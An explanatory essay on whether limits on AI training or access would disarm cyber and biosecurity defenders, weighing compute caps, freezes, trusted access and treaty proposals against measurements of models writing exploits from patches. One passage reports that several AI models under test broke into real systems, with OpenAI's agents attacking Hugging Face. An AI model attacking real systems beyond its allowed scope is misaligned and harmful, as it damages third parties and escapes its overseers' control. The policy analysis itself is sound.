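# Defensive AI and the claim that limits on AI disarm defenders

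## What defenders use AI for, and what a limit on AI would restrict

Defensive AI is the use of artificial intelligence to prevent or repair harm, such as a computer network break-in or a disease outbreak. It is politically contested because some people want binding limits on AI, while their opponents say such limits would disarm defenders and leave attackers with their tools. Supporters of limits reply that the defences run on systems a limit could leave unrestricted. A third camp wants to build and distribute the defences first. The word "limit" covers several measures, which would have very different effects on a hospital or a software maintainer.

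Defenders use AI in five main ways. Models search programs for flaws, as Google's Big Sleep does. They also write and test fixes. Entries in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, had to do this without human help. In network monitoring, models look for intruders, flag unusual traffic and rank the alerts for human staff. In biosurveillance, they continuously search clinical records, wastewater samples and other data for early signs of disease outbreaks. In countermeasure design, they propose vaccines, drugs or antibodies for laboratories to test.

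Much of the defensive use of AI is still at an early stage, at least in software. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that AI already speeds up monitoring and some repairs, but that the best results still come from controlled or pilot settings.

### The life of a vulnerability

Suppose a small open-source library decodes images, and a phone maker builds it into every phone it makes. Each image file contains a number that gives the length of the data, and the library uses that number without checking it. An attacker who writes a false number there can make the phone run any code the attacker chooses.

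That mistake is a vulnerability. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of such flaws, defines the term broadly in its handbook *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* as any condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. For most purposes, "a flaw that an attacker could use" is close enough. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the library's maintainers do not know about it.

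A researcher or a criminal might find a software flaw by reading the code, by fuzzing (feeding the program large numbers of unexpected inputs until it fails) or by using an AI model. As CERT/CC puts it, "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too." An attacker who finds the flaw first can use it for as long as nobody else notices.

The researcher then has to confirm that the flaw is real, since a suspicious line of code is often harmless. To do this, the researcher writes a proof of concept, in this case an image file that reliably crashes the library. An exploit goes further and uses the flaw, for example to take control of the phone. Defenders and attackers do the same work with the same tools up to the crash, which is why it is so hard to give the skill to only one side.

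The researcher then tells the maintainers in private, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Maintainers get a deadline because without one they may never fix the flaw, and they get time before publication because publishing a flaw that has no fix helps attackers. Anthropic, whose models find flaws in bulk, describes its policy in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026). The company gives maintainers 90 days, plus 14 more if they are making progress, but aims for seven days if attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw. A human researcher generally confirms each report before it goes out, and Anthropic tries to agree a pace with any project due to receive a large batch. If maintainers don't respond within 30 days, it aims to take the matter to an outside coordinator.

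During this private phase, attackers may learn of the flaw either by finding it independently or through a leak. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties join and the flaw has to stay secret for longer.

The maintainers now write and publish a patch, a change to the library that removes the flaw. The patch protects nobody until it reaches their devices, but attackers can already compare the old code with the new and work back to the flaw. Once a flaw is public and only some devices have the fix, it is called an N-day. The time a device spends waiting for the fix is the patch gap.

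That comparison used to take scarce experts weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much Anthropic's models shorten it. They gave the models 18 security fixes for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, without the accompanying advisories. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the test, produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. The median wait between a fix and the Firefox release that carried it was 19 days, which is fast by industry standards. On 21 Windows patches, without source code, the same model built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at roughly $2,000 each.

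These are a developer's measurements of its own products. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, which is easier to attack than the whole browser, and a real attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But the difference between an hour and 19 days is large enough that a gap would remain even if the measurements were off by a lot.

Installation is the last step and often the slowest. Willis (2025), of Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, describes an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap". In the example, the library has its fix but the phone maker has not yet built it into an update. The phone stays vulnerable until that update arrives and its owner installs it. Project Zero allows 30 days for this when a fix comes in on time. It has also begun to announce, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected,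 but not what the flaw is, so that companies further down the chain know to expect a fix. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. Both periods protect users only if attackers cannot work out the flaw from the patch, and Xiao and colleagues give good reason to doubt that.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimates that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch came out. In 2018 the figure was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

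The average is easy to misread because it covers only the flaws that attackers used. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports figures from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). More than 40,000 vulnerabilities received catalogue numbers in 2025. The US government's list of exploited flaws grew by about 400 that year, and only around 40 of those were zero-days when attackers first used them. By these figures, most exploited flaws were already known when the attacks began, so installing patches faster would have stopped many of the attacks. The average can still be below zero because it comes from different data, and a few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months can pull a mean down that far.

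Many intrusions also don't begin with a software flaw. Kutscher reports that exploits were the way in for 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated. Other attackers talked their way in by phone, which patching can't prevent, or used access that an earlier intruder had left open.

### Frontier, narrow and open-weight models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so last year's frontier models are now ordinary. *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance for network defenders from New Zealand's NCSC, singles out these models because they have proved able to discover vulnerabilities in software products.

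A narrow system does one kind of job and is of little use outside it. Programs that flag odd network traffic or predict the weather are narrow. A narrow system can still be large. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the European Commission excludes a specialised model for transcription or weather forecasting from the rules for general-purpose AI if it lacks broader abilities, even if its training took more computation than the threshold in those rules.

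An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The term doesn't indicate how capable the model is. Once the parameters are published, anyone can run the model and nobody can recall it, so defenders and attackers can both rely on having it permanently. CSIS notes that open-weight models either lack safeguards against misuse or have safeguards that users can easily remove.

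### Measuring the size of a model

A cap is a binding limit on how large or how capable a newly trained model may be. Proposals usually state it in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, sets out the standard estimate.

A language model trains on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to see how each parameter should change takes about twice as many again, four per parameter. That makes six, so

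training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP

Nvidia's H100, a modern training chip, can perform close to 10¹⁵ operations a second but in practice reaches perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a thousand of them would finish this run in a little over a day.

The formula is a good approximation. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters go into the formula.

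Training compute is a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations, and recent models gain a good deal from extra reasoning while they answer, which training compute leaves out. Compute also depends on how long a model is trained, as well as on its number of parameters. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports two worked examples from the Commission. A model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, and one with only 1 billion took 6.5 × 10²³, almost nine times as much, because its developer trained it for much longer. Still, a developer can estimate compute before training starts, which is a large practical advantage.

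A compute threshold can trigger extra requirements without capping the compute developers use. Under the EU's AI Act, developers may still train general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but they take on extra duties, such as testing the model, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents. CSIS wants the US government to review models above some level of compute for 30 days before release, which would delay a defender's new tool by a month but leave existing tools available.

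### Four kinds of restraint

Under a cap on new training, defenders could keep using the models they have today and add any new model that stayed under the cap. They would lose the larger models that developers would otherwise have trained, and any flaws or drug candidates those models would have found. The size of that loss depends on how high the cap is and how long it stays at that level. Because training methods improve, models under a fixed compute cap would keep getting better. That would help defenders, but it also means the cap would not hold capability constant.

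A freeze at today's level is harsher because it would forbid any model more capable than the best existing one, however little compute the training took. Today's defensive tools would keep working but stop improving, and recent improvement has been steep. Xiao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could turn 2 out of 18 Firefox fixes into a working crash, while Opus 4.8 could do so for 11. A freeze at Opus 4.5 would have prevented defenders from getting that much better at confirming flaws, but it would also have prevented attackers from making the same gain. Much would depend on the exact terms, in particular whether developers could still retrain an existing model on new software or newly discovered pathogens.

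Limits on who may use a model do not restrict training. Developers have imposed some of these limits themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* describes how developers withheld Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from the public while software vendors used them to repair their own products. Under this arrangement, known as trusted access, vetted defenders keep the strongest tools and have a head start on attackers until somebody else builds a comparable model. Unvetted defenders, who may include a volunteer maintainer, a small water company or a hospital abroad, go without these tools but still have to install the rush of patches that the vetted ones produce.

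Of these measures, only withdrawing a model already in use takes away something defenders have. This happened more or less by accident in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not demand a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

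Mythos 5 was itself a trusted-access model, which Anthropic had restricted to selected cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. The people who lost it were therefore the people a vetting scheme is meant to serve, though they kept Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that companies that had built the withdrawn models into their own software could face interruptions even if none of their staff were foreign. A defender who depends on one company's model can lose it in an afternoon, a risk that doesn't apply to an open-weight model running on the defender's own machines.

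Any of these restraints can apply to one country or to all. The June order applied to an American company but not to any foreign developer. Likewise, if the United States alone adopted a cap, American developers would stop there, while attackers elsewhere could use whatever models foreign developers went on to train. This could matter soon because, according to most assessments cited by CSIS, China either already has models with comparable cyber abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. A cap that applied to every country would set the same limit for new models on both sides, except any trained in secret.

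## The case that limits on AI disarm defenders

The charge that limits disarm defenders sounds like a single claim, but it needs four premises:

1. Defence needs capabilities that the limit forbids.
2. Attackers keep those capabilities, or gain them, in spite of the limit.
3. Defenders turn those capabilities into enough protection to outweigh any harm that the limit prevents.
4. No workable exemption exists for defenders.

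The conclusion fails if any one of these is missing. A hospital whose defences run on permitted models loses nothing. If the limit also stops attackers, neither side can use the restricted AI, which may still be a loss but doesn't leave defenders facing a better-armed enemy. A working exemption restores whatever defenders lost to the limit.

How good defenders have to be at using the capability depends on how far the limit holds attackers back, and a little algebra helps. Let D be the harm that defenders would prevent with the forbidden capability, A the extra harm that attackers would do with it, and s the share of A that the limit prevents. The limit makes people less safe on balance when

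D > s × A

If attackers escape the limit entirely, s is 0 and any protection is enough for the argument to hold. If the limit prevents half of the attackers' gain, defenders have to prevent more than half as much harm as attackers would have added. Defenders have to prevent more harm than attackers would have added only if the limit stops every attacker. So the more an opponent of the limit concedes that it would slow attackers down, the more they have to prove about defenders. If nobody installs the fixes, D is 0 and the argument fails whatever attackers do.

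### Saxe's case for open access

Joshua Saxe gives the fullest version of this argument in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. Saxe, who has had a long career in corporate security, wrote the piece in June 2026, after the US order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The essay starts from the premise that defenders were already doing badly. Companies hire penetration testers to try to break into their networks, and in Saxe's experience the testers reached their goals alarmingly often. Every organisation has a backlog of unrepaired weaknesses, and its security staff have time for only the most obvious risks.

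Saxe infers that attackers are not short of zero-days, or unknown flaws, since they can generally get into a network when they choose. If a shortage had been holding them back, AI tools would have caused a surge in break-ins, and Saxe sees none. Saxe concedes that many intrusions go unnoticed, but argues that intruders who stay on a network and do anything useful there are sometimes caught, so a big rise would be noticeable.

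On this account, defenders lack labour. Saxe hopes that "for every one human security engineer we might eventually field a hundred agents", which would find and fix bugs, spot badly configured systems and in time make the repairs on their own. Saxe thinks these agents will be built only if as many kinds of defender as possible have access to the best models, including junior engineers, open-source volunteers and graduate students.

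Saxe objects to release restrictions, guardrails and the practice of passing security questions to a weaker model, all of which limit access. The essay doesn't discuss a cap on training, and part of it would help someone defend one. Saxe calls frontier models "only one ingredient" and says the hard work is building reliable systems around them. Defenders could do much of that work with the models they would keep under a cap. Saxe also doesn't rule out restrictions permanently, and promises to say so if the evidence ever favours locking a model down.

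R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* also argues against access limits, and it gives a better reason to expect defenders to use the capability well. Suppose a bank and a thief have the same model. The bank can run it continuously over its own source code, which the thief usually can't do. The bank can also permanently remove a flaw that the thief could only exploit.

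But the institute's evidence about attackers undercuts its case that defenders need the strongest models. To show that attackers already have comparable tools, it cites tests by Aisle, a security startup, in which small open-weight models recognised flaws that Mythos Preview had made famous. Defenders can download the same models, so an opponent of limits who uses this evidence has to explain why those models are good enough for attackers but not for defenders. One possible explanation is that Aisle gave its models the relevant code and searching a whole operating system is harder, but that difficulty would hold attackers back as well.

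### Opponents of a pause

Among critics of a pause in development, which amounts to a cap at today's level, Londoño (2026) comes closest to the argument about defenders. *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, responds to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had asked AI companies to pause after several models under test broke into real systems. Londoño sees the most serious case, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a reason not to pause. Londoño argues that the attack revealed a route that defenders had not thought of and could now close, and that a well-staffed criminal group might have managed the same attack with a weaker model and more people. On this view, defenders need the strongest models to stay ahead, and a pause would let attackers catch up.

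Londoño's point about staffing fits well with Saxe's about labour. Attackers can make up for a weaker model with more people, but defenders can't if they are short-staffed. This is probably the best reason to think defence needs the capabilities a cap would forbid.

The prediction that attackers would catch up is less well supported. Londoño assumes that defenders are ahead today. If every developer stopped, attackers could catch up but not overtake them, and defenders would have time to make repairs before then. The pause would leave defenders worse off if somebody kept training, or if equal tools favour the attacker, but Londoño doesn't argue that either is true.

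Londoño also extends the case to medicine. Sanders had cited new viruses that Stanford researchers made with the help of AI. Londoño replies that these viruses kill bacteria, including strains that had become resistant to a natural virus, and could one day treat infections that drugs no longer cure.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* opposes both an AI treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a bill that would ban building more AI computing power in the United States. "Unilateral disarmament does not work," it concludes, "especially for a country already under attack." The term "unilateral disarmament" fairly describes the construction ban, at least for future models, because the ban would bind only the United States. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* says much the same of a proposed freeze on large data centres,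 arguing that it "pauses American AI."

The Free Beacon's argument against a treaty, which would not be unilateral, relies on a prediction that countries would cheat or stay out. Its evidence is that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the non-proliferation treaty. Supporters of limits could reasonably call four in more than fifty years a success. The article adds that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools, but a cap on new training wouldn't require anyone to give up existing tools.

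Opponents of limits have good authority for saying that attackers will soon be better equipped. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that models capable of serious cyber exploitation were "months away" from broad availability, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. The warning is a strong argument against withholding today's models from defenders for long, but a much weaker one against a cap, which concerns models that nobody has trained yet.

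US officials also use the language of disarmament, though not always about the same thing. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, rejected a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Stanley was talking about military rivalry with China, and he listed contracting, intelligence, logistics and warfighting as uses. His argument leaves open whether a water company could repair its software under a cap.

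The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made an early version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Andreessen dismissed most fears about AI but accepted that it will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, as an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) shows. He proposed letting companies build as fast as they can while governments and industry use AI to "maximize society's defensive capabilities". He opposed any brake on development but assumed that defence would keep up. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023) highlights one example, a system for proving that people and content are real, to counter AI-made fakes. It is not clear that such a system would need a frontier model.

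Other well-known opponents of a slowdown give reasons that may be good grounds for opposing a cap but have little to do with defenders, so they don't support the claim that a cap would disarm them. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that AI taking over the world is science fiction and that today's systems are not clever enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He has also attacked limits on access, calling it medieval obscurantism to block a tool as too dangerous, according to Xataka's *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned in a statement for a hearing that "fear-based policies" would let China win. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

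### If attackers already have enough zero-days

Saxe's point about zero-days also weakens Saxe's own case. If attackers have more ways in than they need, removing one protects a company very little, so the thousands of new flaws found by frontier models help defenders less than one would think from the headlines.

The natural reply is that the benefit comes from repair and configuration. An AI agent could install an overdue patch, close a service left open to the internet or cancel a former employee's password. Lackey (2026), in *The Dream of the 1990s Is Alive Again in Cybersecurity*, recalls a long-running joke among security teams that zero-days get the attention while "550-days", flaws that have been public for a year and a half, cause most breaches. More labour would help a lot with these older flaws.

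This work probably doesn't need ever stronger models. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, opposes a "top-down regulatory regime" for AI, but says "the newest, shiniest object" is not necessarily the only fix. According to MeriTalk's *Cairncross*, he blames much of the problem on old systems and devices that their makers no longer support, which organisations have neglected for decades. The more the case for openness depends on routine maintenance, the harder it is to argue that a cap on future models would deprive defenders of something essential.

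Extra labour doesn't turn directly into repairs either. As Ezra and Zhang (2026) explain in *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed*, somebody has to learn of the flaw, find the affected machines, test the fix, schedule it and check the result. An agent can do some of this faster, but it can't remove the risk that an update breaks something. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. After that, few hospitals will let an agent install patches unsupervised. Configuration is more promising, since a company can often correct its own settings without waiting for anyone else's patch.

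Attackers need labour as well. After finding a flaw, they have to turn it into a reliable exploit, which took about three weeks of skilled work on average, according to earlier research cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). Ezra and Zhang, writing in the newsletter of Andreessen's investment firm, argue that this step was the real bottleneck for attackers and that it came to need little labour in 2025 and 2026, while patching got no faster. They have an interest in saying so, since their article is about what investors should fund.

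Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* reports similar evidence. Heelan gave agents built on two commercial models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, a zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. The tests added modern protections and restrictions on what the exploit could do. The agents wrote more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four.

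Saxe may be right that attackers already had enough zero-days and still be wrong that AI gives them little. If an engineer can run a hundred agents, so can a criminal, whose agents don't have to wait for a maintenance window. Chauvin argues in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that AI search for flaws should favour defence in the long run, after a rough 2026 and 2027 in which patches spread too slowly, but that AI exploit writing mostly favours attack. If Chauvin is right, whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on the year and on whether the tool finds flaws or writes exploits.

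The lack of a surge in break-ins is weaker evidence than it looks. When Saxe wrote, Anthropic had released its strongest cyber models only to selected users, so the lack of a surge could mean that openness is safe or that the restrictions were working. Later, in October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind much of the web, leaked before their fix was ready. In *AI #191*, Zvi called it probably the worst day in cybersecurity history so far. But a leak can happen without AI, so this is little evidence of whether the models help attackers or defenders more.

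### Encryption, Metasploit and fuzzing as precedents

Saxe argues that regulators have made this mistake before. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, fearing that criminals and foreign states would use it to hide their communications. It dropped most of those controls by 2000. Critics raised similar fears about Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made exploits, and Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with hundreds of hacking tools. Fuzzing, which feeds software random or malformed inputs to find bugs, also helps both attackers and defenders. In each case, Saxe writes, the argument that such tools benefit defenders won "because it was the correct one".

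Saxe cites no study of how any of these tools affected attackers or defenders, and an argument can win a policy debate without being right. Encryption is also a poor guide to a model that writes exploits, because it protects the person who uses it and doesn't break into anything. Metasploit is much closer, because a company can use it to test its own network and an attacker can use it on the same network. But most of its exploits are for flaws that are already public, which a careful defender can patch, while a frontier model can find new ones.

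Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* adds two precedents: open-source software and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws to the owner under agreed rules. It would accept some attackers getting the models too, so long as the models reach the widest possible range of defenders. Bug bounties are an odd precedent for that, because they support recruiting more defenders but not giving everyone the same tools.

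The bigger difference is that encryption software and fuzzers cost little to make and copy. Encryption is mathematics, and supporters of PGP, an email-encryption program, got its source code out of the United States as a printed book. A student can write a fuzzer on a laptop, so restrictions on tools like these mainly limited the people who chose to obey them.

By contrast, few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. Training Meta's 2024 model, Llama 3.1 405B, would keep a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for about three years. A government can also find a large data centre far more easily than it can find a student with a laptop. That advantage disappears once a developer publishes a model or somebody steals it, because copying it costs almost nothing. The precedents therefore support Saxe best where attackers can already download a model as good as the one defenders are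 waiting for. They are a much weaker argument against a cap on models that only a few companies could train.

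## The case that a cap leaves defenders what they need

Most people who want a cap mainly fear that developers will build an AI system smarter than people and lose control of it. Defence against hackers or viruses is a side question for them, so some of the arguments that a cap allows good defence follow from their proposals but are not the reason for them.

### What the advocates propose

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about AI that surpasses humans. The United States and China would lead a coalition that monitors training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and forbids larger ones. Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times as much compute as that limit allows, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight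 model, took about four times as much. The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, possibly for decades.

Scher and colleagues call defensive technology a noble aim but think it will not be enough. Some technologies, such as biological weapons, may favour attack so heavily that nobody can afford the defence. In software, they think defence may win eventually, but they expect a period when AI systems can carry out attacks but have not yet hardened all critical infrastructure. They also admit that their treaty gives up beneficial AI capabilities, so their case is that any loss to defenders is worth it.

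In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised in March 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to close the "gates" to AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people. Developers would instead build "Tool AI", which people direct and control. His example of a cap, in an appendix, is 10²⁷ FLOP for training, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling, with a separate limit on the computing power used to run AI.

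In October 2024, the campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed a pause on training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. By February 2025, its proposal was to pause training of "the most powerful general AI systems" (PauseAI, 2025). In both versions, PauseAI urges the United States to act at once but concedes that no country will hold back for long unless the others do too.

A milder position has much wider support inside the industry. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of July 2026, calls on the US government to help build the means of slowing AI down in case that becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Its signatories want this partly for defence, so that they have the option to "buy time to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight" (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece,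 2026).

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the rate at which models improve "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He thinks that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well, but says this does not mean halting training. In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that AI systems, properly directed, are likely to be "among our best tools for defending" against careless or malicious AI. Amodei, whose company sells such tools, is the best-known advocate of slowing down, and on the question of defenders he agrees with the opponents of a cap.

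### Stopping the attackers' models too

A cap that binds every developer stops both attackers' and defenders' models from improving. In the inequality D > s × A, a cap that held everywhere would push s towards 1, and the closer s is to 1, the larger D must be for the opponents' argument about defenders to hold.

The cap can work even if attackers don't obey it. Criminal gangs rent, download or steal models from developers instead of training their own frontier models, so if no developer trains a stronger model, the gangs don't get one. Only a fairly small number of companies and governments have to comply.

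Time could also help defenders more than attackers. A given model can find only some of the flaws in a program. If no better model arrives, a maintainer can fix those flaws one by one without a newer model exposing more. Programmers would still add new flaws with new code, and attackers would still exploit old ones that nobody had patched. But the attackers' tools would at least not improve during the period of danger that Scher and colleagues expect.

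All this assumes compliance, as the advocates recognize. *Keep the Future Human* acknowledges that a developer can generally get round a local ban by moving elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. PauseAI's request that America go first is therefore the proposal most open to the charge that it disarms defenders.

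In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". This plan limits the possible loss to defenders, provided the US government can tell when the talks have failed.

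Opponents reply that governments could not check such a deal. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, makes this point about Amodei's milder proposal, arguing that from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors inside, but that helps only with data centres the inspectors know about.

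One objection applies even to a cap that works for a while. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that many safety measures make the world more fragile. He says defenders can build up their defences as models improve if weak models spread, but will face a very strong model all at once, with no practice, if a restriction holds for years and then breaks. Cotra answers that this assumes defence wins as long as it builds up gradually.

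Narayanan's worry seems right for a restriction that keeps everyone from encountering dangerous models at all, but it is less persuasive about a cap adopted now. Defenders would still face today's models, which already write working exploits, so they would get plenty of practice, though not against anything stronger.

### Keeping the models that already exist

A cap restricts new training, so defenders could keep using every existing model. Under MIRI's draft, the coalition would permit chips that run existing models, and inspectors would distinguish these from chips that train new ones. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in one place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have enough memory to run DeepSeek-R1, so a hospital could run that model on its own machines without an inspector. A big security company would have to use a monitored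 data centre.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that governments will cap training without withdrawing existing models, which Scher and colleagues don't promise. They write that if somebody has already trained a system that could cause catastrophic harm when people run it, governments must control its use as well as the training of new systems. They published in November 2025, before Xiao and colleagues measured what Claude Mythos Preview could do with a Firefox patch, and nobody has settled whether such a model would count as that dangerous. But the better a model is at finding and exploiting flaws, the stronger the case for switching it off, so defenders could lose the models they would miss most. A government can also withdraw a model without a cap, as the US order of June 2026 showed.

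Aguirre's limit on running AI, 10²⁰ operations a second, is far less likely to hurt defenders. That is about 100,000 H100s running at full capacity, more than any water company will need. A developer that serves millions of customers from one model might reach the limit if regulators counted all the copies together.

Opponents can also reply that old models become outdated as programmers adopt new languages and libraries and as viruses evolve. This is true but easy to exaggerate, because a user can give an existing model a new program's source code or a new virus's genetic sequence to work on. The model will still be worse with whatever appeared after its training, and how much worse depends on whether developers are allowed to update it.

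Whether defenders can keep updating a model under a cap depends heavily on how the rules count compute. Under the rules in the appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, the compute for fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data) is added to the model's original total. DeepSeek-R1 has used about 0.4% of Aguirre's 10²⁷ FLOP cap, which leaves ample room for updates. If a regulator applied the same accounting to MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP cap, nobody could fine-tune DeepSeek-R1 at all, because it is already four times over the limit.

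The research ban would cost defenders something as well. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could match Llama 3.1 405B, which took 38 times as much, after

ln 38 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 3.3 years

MIRI's draft treaty would deliberately block further improvements to capped models, because the same improvements would eventually let someone build a dangerous system on ordinary computers. Supporters of limits therefore can't defend this treaty by telling defenders that capped models will keep improving.

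### Tool AI and narrow defences

Aguirre's Tool AI proposal gives the most positive account of what defenders would have under a cap. Aguirre argues that the danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at a level beyond humans. A system that lacks one of these, such as a program that reads medical scans better than any radiologist but does nothing else, can be extremely capable and still be permitted. Developers could also keep training and using smaller models under the caps, and *Keep the Future Human* predicts that Tool AI would still be an enormous industry.

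The other proposals also leave room for narrow systems. Scher and colleagues want explicit exceptions for safe uses built for one application, such as self-driving cars, and PauseAI's later wording covers only "general" systems. If the most useful defences are narrow, such a cap would take little away from defenders, though lawmakers might struggle to write one.

Programs for network monitoring and biosurveillance clearly fit under the cap, since they don't need to plan or write code. Aguirre also hopes for more ambitious AI-powered software that proves things about other programs. A proof covers every input a program could receive, not just the ones somebody tested.

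The image library trusted a false length. A valid proof that it never reads or writes outside its allotted memory would rule out that mistake, whatever file an attacker sent. People can already write such proofs for short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre expects AI to extend them to much more complex ones. In the essay, Aguirre mainly wants to use them to keep AI under control, for example by proving that a human can shut a system down, but a phone maker could use the same method just as well. Aguirre calls the programme very ambitious and describes the power of such software as still "coming". How soon defenders could have it would depend on how much progress the cap allowed.

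The claim that the best defences are narrow is empirical, and the evidence so far from software repair seems to count against it. Xiao and colleagues tested general-purpose models. Saxe's hundred agents per engineer would need considerable autonomy and generality, because they would have to read unfamiliar code, decide what is wrong, write a fix and test it, much of the time without supervision. Amodei's remark that the same systems serve both attack and defence sums up the opponents' reply, and the way to answer it is to test smaller models on the same tasks.

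Even a system with a narrow use may be built from a general model. Developers often make a small model by training it on the output of a large one, a method known as distillation. Aguirre's accounting adds the large model's training compute to the small model's total, so a small bug-finder distilled from a model above the cap would also be above the cap, however modest its abilities.

### Threats that come from the models themselves

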